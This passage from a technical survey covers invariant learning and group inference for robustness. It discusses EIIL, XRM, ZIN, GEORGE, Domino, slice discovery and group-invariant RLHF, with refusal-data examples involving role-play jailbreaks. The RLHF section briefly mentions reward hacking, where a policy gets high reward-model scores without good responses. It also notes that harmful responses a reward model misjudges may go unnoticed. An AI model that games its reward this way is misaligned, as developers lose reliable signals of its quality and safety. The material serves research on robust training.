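The right-hand side describes drawing the spurious features first, then a label that depends on them, and finally the features that used to be invariant. The proof turns this into a causal process by writing each step as a fixed function of the earlier variables and independent noise. The label's function is $F^{-1}_{Y \mid X_s}(\eta)$, the inverse of the label's cumulative distribution given $X_s$, where $\eta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. In this process, the spurious features cause the label. When there are several invariant features, the proof swaps only one of them.

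For Colored MNIST, the recipe would be to choose a colour, then a label that matches the colour 85% of the time, and then a digit that matches the label 75% of the time.

The theorem shows that an alternative explanation exists, but that explanation may be implausible. For Waterbirds, the same construction gives an explanation in which the background determines the bird's species. Anyone who knows how Sagawa and colleagues made the images would reject this explanation, but they would be using knowledge that isn't in the images or labels.

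### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

Colored MNIST follows the first process, with shape as $X_1$ and colour as $X_2$. To test the theorem, Lin and colleagues built a counterpart, MCOLOR, using the second process. In MCOLOR, the label matches colour 85% of the time in both training environments, while it matches shape 80% of the time in one, 70% in the other and 10% at test. The table shows test accuracy on both datasets, with the last row for a model given only the invariant feature.

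| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |
| ERM on the invariant feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% | 78.6% |

EIIL splits both datasets by whether colour agrees with the label, as it did for Creager and colleagues, so the second model learns shape, which is the wrong feature on MCOLOR. Training accuracy doesn't reveal this mistake because it is similar on both datasets, at 72.5% on Colored MNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR.

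Any model that gives the shared answer when colour and shape point to the same label must average between 42.5% and 47.5% over the two test sets, whatever it does when the features conflict. This follows from the two test distributions and explains why the three methods without environment labels have similar averages. The measured averages are at the two ends of this range. On this pair of datasets, the methods differ only in which feature they favour.

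A good score on Colored MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence that a method can identify invariant features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert's *Invariant Learning with Annotation-free Environments* infers environments from the internal features of a trained ERM model, and its results on Colored MNIST are close to those of methods that use environment labels. The same method would probably fail on MCOLOR, because the training data there look the same as in Colored MNIST.

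Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM on both datasets and on two "inverse" versions, in which shape is the better predictor in training. If two rows have the same training percentages, nobody could tell their datasets apart without environment labels.

| Version | Invariant feature | Colour agrees with label in training | Shape agrees with label in training | ERM | XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape | 85% | 75% | 37% | 71% |
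| MCOLOR | Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |
| Inverse Colored MNIST | Shape | 75% | 85% | 67% | 82% |
| Inverse MCOLOR | Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |

XRM does well whenever shape is the invariant feature, even when shape is also the better predictor. When colour is invariant, XRM falls 28 and 35 points behind ERM. XRM seems to discard the feature that is easier to learn, regardless of which feature predicts the label better.

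The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. If two datasets look the same in training, one model has to be used for both, and its accuracies on the two test sets can add up to at most 115 points. XRM's accuracies add up to 128 for one pair and 122 for the other, and ERM's totals are also above 115. The training runs or the scoring must therefore have differed in something besides the choice of invariant feature.

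### Is the feature learned first the spurious one?

Methods that use a first model's mistakes all assume that the feature a network learns first, or relies on most, is the spurious one.

Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that XRM depends on this assumption and defend it as a reasonable default. They argue that the fastest feature to learn is often a shortcut and that more complex patterns are more likely to hold elsewhere. They also say the assumption is hard to check. The inferred environments are suitable if the environment gives no further information about the label once the invariant features are known, but testing this requires already knowing those features. They therefore offer examples of where XRM succeeds and fails as a guide to when it is appropriate.

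The benchmarks probably make the assumption look safer than it is. Researchers built or adopted datasets such as Waterbirds because standard training relies on a shortcut there. Lin and colleagues' other experiments had more mixed results. EIIL classified land cover from satellite data with 64.8% accuracy in a region absent from training, compared with 58.3% for ERM. But its mean squared error in predicting house prices was 0.96, about twice ERM's 0.48.

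In their simulated data, EIIL did worse than ERM when the invariant feature predicted the label better than the spurious feature did. In one setting, the spurious feature agreed with the label about 85% of the time on average and the invariant feature 80% of the time. EIIL's accuracy in the worst test environment was 49.2%, compared with 25.8% for ERM. When they raised the invariant feature's reliability to 90%, EIIL fell to 16.8% while ERM rose to 57.3%. Shape likewise became the better predictor when Creager and colleagues flipped fewer labels in Colored MNIST.

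Refusal data could have the same problem. Suppose many prompts marked for refusal set up a role-play and few harmless ones do. A model can recognize a role-play quickly but needs longer to learn which underlying requests are dangerous. If the presence or absence of role-play agrees with the refusal label in 85% of prompts, and the model's reading of the underlying request agrees in 75%, the data could match the table of four shares exactly, and both explanations would be possible.

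Perhaps the annotators judged each prompt by what an answer would help someone do, and role-play was just popular with attackers when the developer collected the data. In that case, the role-play framing is spurious. The first model would mainly misclassify harmful requests without role-play and harmless games and stories with it. Upweighting these examples should make the model better at refusing plainly worded harmful requests and reduce over-refusal.

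But the framing may be part of the reason for the label. A developer's policy might tell the model to decline any persona that supposedly has no rules, whatever the user asks next. Role-play as a real, named person can turn a joke into harassment. If the annotators applied rules like these, a method that treats the framing as spurious would train the model to ignore relevant information. Real refusal data probably contain both kinds of case, so neither ignoring role-play nor relying on it would be right for every prompt.

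JTT and XRM would treat the two situations alike because they use only prompts and labels. To tell the situations apart, a developer could consult the written policy or ask annotators to label the same request with and without the role-play. If the label changes, the framing matters. The new labels show the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, which the pooled data can't show.

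### Inferring environments from side information

Lin and colleagues propose to get the missing information from a record $Z$ that accompanies each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to assign each example to one of $K$ environments, or partly to several. It solves

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}} \; R(\omega, \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega, \Phi) - R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k, \Phi) \Big]$$

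As in IRM, $\Phi$ is the representation and $\omega$ is the shared classifier. $R$ is the average loss over all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the loss in environment $k$. Each environment also has its own classifier, $\omega_k$. If $\omega_k$ achieves a lower loss in its environment than $\omega$ does, the features must relate to the label differently there, and the difference in loss counts as a penalty. Training chooses $\rho$ to produce the split with the largest penalty, and $\Phi$ to keep the penalty small even under that split.

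This problem is hard to optimize directly, so the experiments use a squared gradient penalty like IRMv1's. The first stage trains a model by ERM while adjusting $\rho$ to make the penalty as large as possible. The second stage fixes $\rho$ and trains with the penalty. The crucial difference from EIIL's similar procedure is that ZIN must give examples with the same side information the same assignment, whereas EIIL can assign every example separately.

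For ZIN to identify the invariant features, the side information has to meet two conditions:

- Once the invariant features are known, the side information must say nothing more about the label. Otherwise some split would make an invariant feature look unstable, and ZIN would discard it.
- For every spurious feature, there must be some split based on the side information across which the feature's relation to the label changes. Otherwise ZIN has no reason to drop that feature.

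Under some further assumptions, such as that every feature carries information the others lack, ZIN works if and only if both of these conditions hold. The proofs cover selecting from a list of separate features and learning a linear transformation, but not learning nonlinear features with a deep network.

EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign each example to any environment. The environments can then encode the labels, in which case no feature has a stable relation to the label. For the same reason, $Z$ must not be a direct cause or a direct effect of the label.

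A simulation shows what happens when a condition fails. Each example has a location with two coordinates, and the spurious feature's reliability depends only on the second. The invariant feature predicts the label correctly 80% of the time.

| Information used to infer environments | Condition violated | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | None | 77.2% |
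| First coordinate | Spurious feature must vary | 16.8% |
| Input features | No extra information about the label | 26.0% |
| Input features and label | No extra information about the label | 58.9% |

In this setting, using side information unrelated to the change in the spurious feature gave almost the same result as ERM, which scored 16.6%. Using the inputs and labels gave nearly the same result as EIIL, which scored 58.7%.

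Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on three real datasets. They trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of later ones, using construction year as side information. For CelebA, they selected images so that gender was spuriously correlated with smiling. For land cover, they trained on locations outside Africa and tested on locations in Africa.

| Task and measure | Side information | ERM | EIIL | ZIN | IRM with supplied environments |
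|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, worst error (lower is better) | Year built | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| CelebA, worst accuracy | Seven facial attributes | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover, accuracy in Africa | Latitude and longitude | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | Not reported |

The house price result is the most useful for judging the method, because the year of construction is ordinary metadata. ZIN even did better than IRM trained on ten-year environments that the researchers chose by hand. Adding the year to EIIL's inputs did not reduce its average error, which went from 0.96 to 0.97.

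The CelebA result depends more on human labelling. One of the seven attributes is blond hair, which is strongly related to gender, so the attributes partly supply the missing group label. Another is high cheekbones, which may be easier to see when someone smiles and so may violate the first condition. With only one attribute, ZIN did no better than ERM, and with four it reached 63.5%. On land cover, replacing location with climate data lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Climate data also violates the first condition, because climate helps to predict what grows in a place.

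ZIN replaces an assumption about what networks learn first with one about how the side information relates to the label. This new assumption also cannot be verified from the data alone, but people often know enough about how dates or locations were recorded to judge whether the assumption is plausible. For a chat model, conversation metadata could serve as the side information.

### Later attempts to weaken the requirement

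In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for side information in the input. Their method, TIVA, infers environments from parts of the input that are statistically independent of the label. Unlike ZIN's first condition, this independence can be tested without knowing the invariant features.

A variable that is independent of the label can't be an effect of it, because an effect would normally be correlated with its cause. A variable that isn't an effect of the label carries no further information about the label once the label's direct causes are known, which is ZIN's first condition. TIVA also requires that the input contain a part that is independent of the label, and that every spurious feature's relation to the label vary with that part.

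The word "normally" stands for the faithfulness assumption, which is that independence in the data reflects the causal structure and not a numerical coincidence. Colored MNIST contains such a coincidence. Colour and shape agree in 67.5% of images with either label, so whether they agree is independent of the label. But splitting the images this way gives poor environments, because neither feature looks invariant across them. Shape matches the label in 94% of the images where the two agree and 35% of those where they don't, while colour matches it in 94% and 65%. The version of TIVA that only selects from a list of input features would avoid this problem, but the version that learns new features might not.

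TIVA still does well on some tasks. On land cover it reached 68.3%, against 66.1% for ZIN, and on house prices it lowered the worst error from 0.48 to 0.43. On CelebA, without the facial attributes, the version that learns features reached 60.3%, while the version that selects them reached 45.7%, slightly below ERM. In the hardest simulated setting, neither version exceeded 35%, whereas ZIN reached 64.7% when given the time of each example as side information.

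In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. They propose two assumptions that would make the problem solvable. The first is that the spurious parts of a graph vary across training environments in how well they predict the label. The second is that, in every environment, the invariant and spurious parts differ in how strongly they are related to the label.

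They say that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but as written it does not. In the process that starts with $X_1$, the spurious feature's reliability is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, both above the invariant feature's 75%. In the process that starts with $X_2$, it is 80% and 70%, both below the invariant feature's 85%. Both processes satisfy the assumption, yet they produce the same data. The assumption rules out a different case, in which the two features are equally reliable once the environments are pooled.

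GALA separates a first model's correct predictions from its mistakes, then looks for the part of the graph that examples with the same label share across the two sets. On two artificial graph datasets where the invariant part was the better predictor, GALA scored 84.3% and 83.7%, compared with 77.3% and 75.7% for ERM. On two where the spurious part was the better predictor, GALA scored 76.4% and 72.5%, compared with 51.4% and 42.7% for ERM. None of the four datasets is a mirror image of another, so the experiment does not include the test that exposed EIIL's bias.

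### When the environments are known

Even known environments are not always enough. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) studies environments defined by time or another continuous quantity. It shows that, under its assumptions, if every example has its own environment, a penalty on differences in loss between environments fails to identify the invariant feature with probability at least 1/4. Splitting data by exact timestamp would create this situation. ZIN avoids it by forming a few large environments.

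The environments also need to differ in the right ways. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) lists three conditions for identifying the invariant predictors in its model. The relation between the predictors and the outcome must vary between environments if a true invariant predictor is left out, or if a spurious one is added. Spurious predictors must also be unable to compensate exactly for a missing invariant one.

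Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much the environments must differ. They use $\gamma$ for the amount by which the spurious features shift between environments. In a linear model with normally distributed data, where the shifts come from the label, no amount of data can identify the invariant features if the environments do not differ. If they do differ, and the differences cover every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

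$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input, $k$ is the number of invariant ones and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Halving the difference between environments quadruples the data required, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

The general condition that guarantees identification in this model also requires at least one more environment than there are spurious dimensions. EIIL and XRM use two environments, so they can meet this condition only when there is one spurious dimension. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure. Still, the condition is consistent with EIIL's failure when Chen, Xiong and colleagues gave it two independent spurious features.

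Zhou and colleagues also prove a computational limit, assuming that no efficient algorithm solves a certain problem of finding a few relevant features among many. Under that assumption, for some datasets with known environments, an exhaustive search would find the invariant feature from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm could do so reliably. The proof uses worst-case datasets, and many real ones may be easier. In the paper's simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

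They suggest measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If it varies little, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments before collecting more from similar ones.

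## Turning an error set into groups that people can describe

A second model can train on the examples that EIIL, JTT or XRM picks out even if nobody knows what those examples have in common. But a model may fail for several reasons, so a developer who wants to know what went wrong, or to collect more data of the right kind, has to divide the examples further.

### One error set with two failures

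Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts that a chat model should refuse, and the model answers 120 of them. The model has two unrelated weaknesses that the developer doesn't know about: requests in a rarely used language and requests placed inside a long document.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used language | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Inside a long document | 40 | 30 | 75% |
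| All others | 880 | 30 | 3.4% |

A two-way split into right and wrong puts all 120 failures in one group. If retraining fixes every failure in the rare language and nothing else, accuracy on the whole group rises from 0% to 50%. The model still fails on three quarters of the requests inside documents, but the group's accuracy wouldn't show this. Group DRO would miss it too, since it uses the average loss of the whole group.

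Clustering can separate the two weaknesses. Suppose the network represents each prompt by two numbers, $a$ for how unusual the language is and $b$ for how deeply the request is buried, and refuses when the score $2.5 - a - b$ is positive. Ordinary prompts lie around $(0, 0)$, those in the rare language around $(3.5, 0)$ and those inside documents around $(0, 3.5)$. The last two centres are about 5 units apart, so a clustering algorithm can separate these groups if each spreads by about 1 unit in either direction. If the developer clusters all 1,000 prompts and not only the failures, each cluster also includes prompts that the model refused correctly, so the developer can calculate the failure rates in the table.

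The clusters depend heavily on the representation. The average score is −1 for both weaknesses, so clustering by score alone would merge them again. If the representation mostly records subject matter, such as fraud or weapons, the clusters will group examples by subject. If each weakness is also equally common across subjects, every cluster will have a failure rate near 12%, and none will stand out.

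### Clustering within each class: GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses clustering in a training method called GEORGE. The method first trains a network by ERM. It then takes the features from just before the network's last layer, compresses them to one or two dimensions, and clusters the examples of each class separately. Finally, it trains a new network by group DRO with the clusters as groups. It keeps the version of this network with the highest worst-cluster accuracy on validation data, so it needs no group labels.

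The features should contain some information about hidden groups. If two groups in the same class had identically distributed features, the network would be equally accurate on both, because its last layer uses only the features. A difference in accuracy therefore implies that the groups' features differ.

Clustering still requires choosing the number of clusters. GEORGE tries 2 to 10 per class and keeps the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. Ordinary clustering often missed small clusters. When the features are two-dimensional, GEORGE therefore also splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that has a better score and enough examples.

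Sohoni and colleagues tested the effect of the number of clusters on U-MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 and the training set contains only 5% of the usual number of 8s. Accuracy on the worst digit was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with 100. Using too many clusters splits real groups into fragments with little meaning.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. But on both datasets, its automatic procedure selected a single number to cluster by, the example's position relative to the network's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking the examples that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The cluster that best matched waterbirds on land had a precision of about 19%, the same as JTT's error set, so these two results are weak evidence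 for clustering.

On CelebA, clustering features from a network pretrained on a huge image collection, instead of the ERM features, raised the precision of the cluster for blond men from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But the pretrained features had a lower silhouette score, so the automatic procedure would have rejected them. On U-MNIST, clustering the pretrained features never isolated the 8s. A developer who doesn't know the groups has no reliable way to choose between the two kinds of features.

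GEORGE also found groups that nobody had listed. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, it split the 7s into two styles. One small cluster was mostly 7s with a bar through the stem, on which accuracy was below 90%. In ISIC, a set of skin lesion photographs, many benign images contain a coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the benign images without a patch into two kinds. At least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, versus under 7% in every other cluster. The ERM model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a malignant image above a benign one, was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign images were only those that had needed a biopsy.

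Training on these clusters left the second figure almost unchanged, at 0.876. Sohoni and colleagues suspect that such lesions are simply harder to classify. Identifying these lesions is still useful because a clinic could set a different decision threshold for them.

### Slice discovery and Domino

With GEORGE, a person has to look through each cluster to work out what it contains. Slice discovery aims to find groups, called slices, that a person can recognize. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires a slice to have a high error rate and to be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept familiar to an expert. For example, models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays may rely on the chest drain used to treat the condition, and miss patients who don't have a drain yet.

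Their method, Domino, represents each input with a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lies near phrases that describe it. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each slice $S_j$ has a typical location, true label and prediction. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

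Here $z_i$ is the input's location, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering by content, and the clusters may just follow topic. With a very large $\gamma$, the clusters approach the cells of the confusion matrix, which sorts examples by true label and prediction alone. Intermediate values favor clusters of similar inputs with the same type of mistake.

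To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's examples and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino by planting failures in 1,235 combinations of dataset and model. Some planted groups were rare, some lacked a feature that normally accompanied the label, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For natural images, it ranked the group's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. The main measure checks only the ten examples that best fit each group Domino proposes, so a success doesn't mean that Domino recovered most of the planted group.

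Domino's mixture model was about twice as precise as GEORGE's clustering at finding rare and mislabelled groups in natural images, but sorting examples by true label and prediction worked better than the mixture model for spurious correlations. Waterbirds failures come from a spurious correlation, so the error set alone may be enough there. Clustering is more useful when failures have other causes. If it finds a coherent cluster of mislabelled examples, the right fix is to correct the labels, whereas JTT would upweight those examples.

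### Testing a description

A description can fit a slice well without predicting errors. In the example of 1,000 prompts, "long prompt" describes all 40 requests placed inside documents. Suppose 300 of the ordinary prompts are also long and about 10 of them fail, the usual rate for ordinary prompts. Then about 40 of the 340 long prompts fail, or 11.8%, which is no higher than the overall rate of 12%. Among prompts that fit the description "request placed inside a document", 75% fail.

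Domino describes a slice with the phrases closest to it and doesn't test whether inputs that match the description fail more often. A developer could test this by collecting new inputs that match and comparing their failure rate with that of similar inputs that don't. The inputs should be new because someone who tries many descriptions on the same errors will find some that fit by chance.

*GH-ESD* (2025) looks for failure patterns in vision models that locate objects, and checks them as part of the search. A language model proposes the patterns, a second model finds the image regions that match each one, and a statistical analysis tests the patterns against errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) raises the concern that descriptions from a separate model may not reflect why the failing model fails. It looks for slices among the human-readable concepts that the failing model uses to make predictions, but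 this requires a model built around such concepts.

### A tree of easy and hard examples

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, the source of the earlier formula for the share of rare groups among a biased model's mistakes, makes the division part of the finished model. Its neural classification tree begins with one node per class and a short round of training. Each training example then moves to an "easy" node if the network classified it correctly and a "hard" node if it didn't. If $\ell_t$ is the example's node in round $t$, and $d_t$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, its next node is

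$$\ell_{t+1} = 2\ell_t + d_t$$

Two classes become four nodes, and the network learns to predict which node an image belongs to. For a new image, the highest-scoring node gives the predicted class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard training examples. Another round can split each node again, but a hard node with fewer than 20 training examples merges back into its easy neighbour.

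The method chooses the number of rounds without group labels by treating the nodes from the first split as groups. It stops when the lowest validation accuracy among them falls clearly below its best value so far. The rank correlation between this lowest accuracy and true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 to 0.92 on Waterbirds, CelebA and a five-class Colored MNIST, but only 0.43 on U-MNIST, where ERM already classifies many of the rare 8s correctly.

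The table shows worst-group accuracy. ExMap clusters heatmaps of the parts of each image that influenced the prediction. Only group DRO uses group labels.

| Dataset | Training images in smallest group | ERM | GEORGE | ExMap | Classification tree | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 63.3% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 40.3% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
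| U-MNIST | 234 | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Colored MNIST, five classes | about 13 | 0.0% | 76.4% | not tested | 72.9% | 78.5% |

The tree did much better than GEORGE on the two photographic datasets and slightly worse on the two digit datasets. On ISIC, it had the highest AUROC for images without a patch, 0.924, just above ERM's 0.922. Its average accuracy on CelebA was 88.4%, compared with 95.7% for ERM.

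The hard nodes captured 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land, 73% of blond men and 71% of the 8s, but only 47% of benign lesions without a patch. These figures measure recall, and precision could be much lower. The easy waterbird node kept 89.5% of waterbirds on water. If the new images had the training set's group sizes, the other 10.5% would be 111 images, while the hard waterbird node would hold only 42 waterbirds on land. Some of the 111 would go to landbird nodes, but most images in the hard waterbird node could still be waterbirds on water.

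A two-way split can put different failure groups in the same node. In the five-class Colored MNIST, each class has one usual colour and four unusual ones, which makes 20 rare groups. The hard nodes contained 84% of the images with unusual colours, but each node held all four unusual colours of its class in roughly equal shares. Splitting again may not separate them, because the split depends only on which examples the network gets right. The tree would also put the rare-language prompts and the requests inside documents in the same hard node.

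The paper also argues that separate outputs for easy and hard examples can do better than any single linear classifier. In its numerical example, a single classifier has an error of at least 15.9% on one of the two groups, while two specialists each have an error of 1.3% on their own group. But assigning an example to the right specialist requires knowing whether the background agrees with the label, which, together with the background, reveals the label. A tree has only the image. In this example, if the four combinations of label and background count equally, the background carries no information about the label, so no classifier of any kind could get the worst-group error below 15.9%.

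### Very small groups

Clustering becomes much harder when a group has very few examples. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using nine training sets drawn from five image datasets. Eight of the sets had 1,000 images across training and validation, and each of their smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images.

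To infer groups, they used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which records how much each feature contributed to each prediction and clusters these records. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, using their knowledge of the spurious feature they were looking for. They still obtained adequate labels for only five of the nine sets. The labels were nearly perfect when the spurious feature was the brightness of a plain background. When it was the opacity of a watermark on portraits, only 20% of the 30 images in one inferred group belonged there.

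Some clusters followed features nobody had planned to study. One grouped tissue images by a black bar across part of the picture, and another grouped portraits by background colour. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have relied on it. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this, so they could not tell whether these clusters were errors or discoveries.

They also compared five ways of correcting a biased model:

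- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group.
- Group DRO continues training the whole network.
- P-ClArC removes the direction in feature space that corresponds to the spurious feature.
- RR-ClArC penalizes the network's sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed, and the edits that left it unchanged join the training data with their original label.

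The table averages their results across datasets, giving equal weight to each of the four groups in a dataset.

| Method | All nine sets, true group labels | Five sets, true group labels | Same five sets, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
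| CFKD (uses no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

All five methods helped on average, and CFKD had the highest score on six of the nine sets. But CFKD's teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert, gave it reliable judgements that the other methods lacked. Bender also helped develop CFKD. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the network had already learned to classify.

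Choosing settings was unreliable for every method that used group labels. A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. This may explain why group DRO sometimes did better with inferred labels than with true ones.

### Slice discovery for language models

Most slice discovery research concerns images. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that work on text has mainly covered a few narrow tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. It extends slice discovery to language models by automatically searching for specific differences in performance between them.

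In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) add a human annotator to the search. Their method groups errors that probably belong together and asks the annotator whether selected examples share a pattern. In tests on toxic comment classification, asking about the examples the method was least certain of usually worked best. On several slices, this gave competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels for which examples belong to a slice.

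People had already defined the slices in this experiment, so it measures how much effort an annotator needs to find examples of a known kind of failure. An annotator who noticed a few requests hidden in documents among the 120 failed prompts could use such a method to find the others. But someone would still have to notice the pattern first, and the 30 scattered failures may not have one.

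## Inferred groups in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The methods described so far recognize mistakes directly by comparing a model's predictions with correct labels. Developers also train chat models on a looser signal, a score that estimates how much people would like a response. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied EIIL's idea to this kind of training in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*. They used the scores instead of labels to infer groups.

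### From preferences to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example conversations. They then ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

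$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

In the third stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a network called the critic estimates how much reward to expect. The reward usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$:

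$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps responses varied and close to the kind on which the reward model is reliable. Without it, the policy may produce responses that score highly without being good, a problem known as reward hacking. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

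### Splitting responses by return

Zheng and colleagues start from the observation that reinforcement learning tends to collect quick rewards on easy data and neglect harder data. They want a policy whose average return, meaning its accumulated reward, is the same in every group. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ responses, they define this return as

$$R_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

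where $a_t$ is the token (a word or part of a word) written at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text up to that point, and $R_t$ is the reward from that step onward.

Nobody labels the groups. An extra output on the critic, with parameters $\phi$, estimates the probability that each response belongs to each group. It learns to make the groups' returns as different as possible, while the policy learns to earn a high return and keep the groups' returns similar:

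$$\max_\phi \; \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_M), \qquad \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) R_t\Big] - \beta\, \text{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_M)$$

EIIL infers its environments once, from a fixed reference model. Here the two steps alternate throughout training, because the policy's responses keep changing. The goal is also weaker than IRM's, because a policy can get equal returns in two groups while relying on a spurious feature, as long as the feature raises reward equally in both.

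Zheng and colleagues also use the groups to adjust the KL penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \eta\; p_\phi(g_{\text{high}} \mid x, y)\; \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p_\phi(g_{\text{high}} \mid x,y)$ is the probability that a response belongs to the group with the higher return. The penalty is multiplied by this probability, so at 0.2 it has 20% of its usual strength. The policy can therefore explore more on the harder group, while the stronger penalty on the easier group discourages reward hacking.

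The training objective largely determines what kind of groups this method finds. With two groups, the variance depends only on the difference between their average returns. For any given group sizes, that difference is largest when every response in one group has a higher return than every response in the other. The classifier can only approximate this split from the critic's features. In the experiments, rewards rose quickly but unsteadily in one group and slowly but steadily in the other. Zheng and colleagues call the groups "simple" and "difficult", but their results don't link either group to an attack class or harm category. Since the classifier's input includes the response as well as the prompt, two responses to the same jailbreak can fall into different groups.

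Relying on the reward model is a bigger problem for finding unlisted attacks. If the model wrongly gives a harmful response a high score, that response probably goes into the easy group. The hard group contains responses that the model already scores low.

### Results on Llama 2

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. For dialogue, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 52,000 shared conversations and trained the reward model on Anthropic's public preference data, which has 161,000 training comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained a version to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 and human judges compared responses from models trained with the new method to those from models trained in other ways. Each cell below gives the new method's win and loss percentages, and the rest were ties.

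| Opponent | Harmful prompts, GPT-4 | Harmful prompts, people | Ordinary requests, GPT-4 | Summaries, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.9 / 19.8 | 57.4 / 17.3 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
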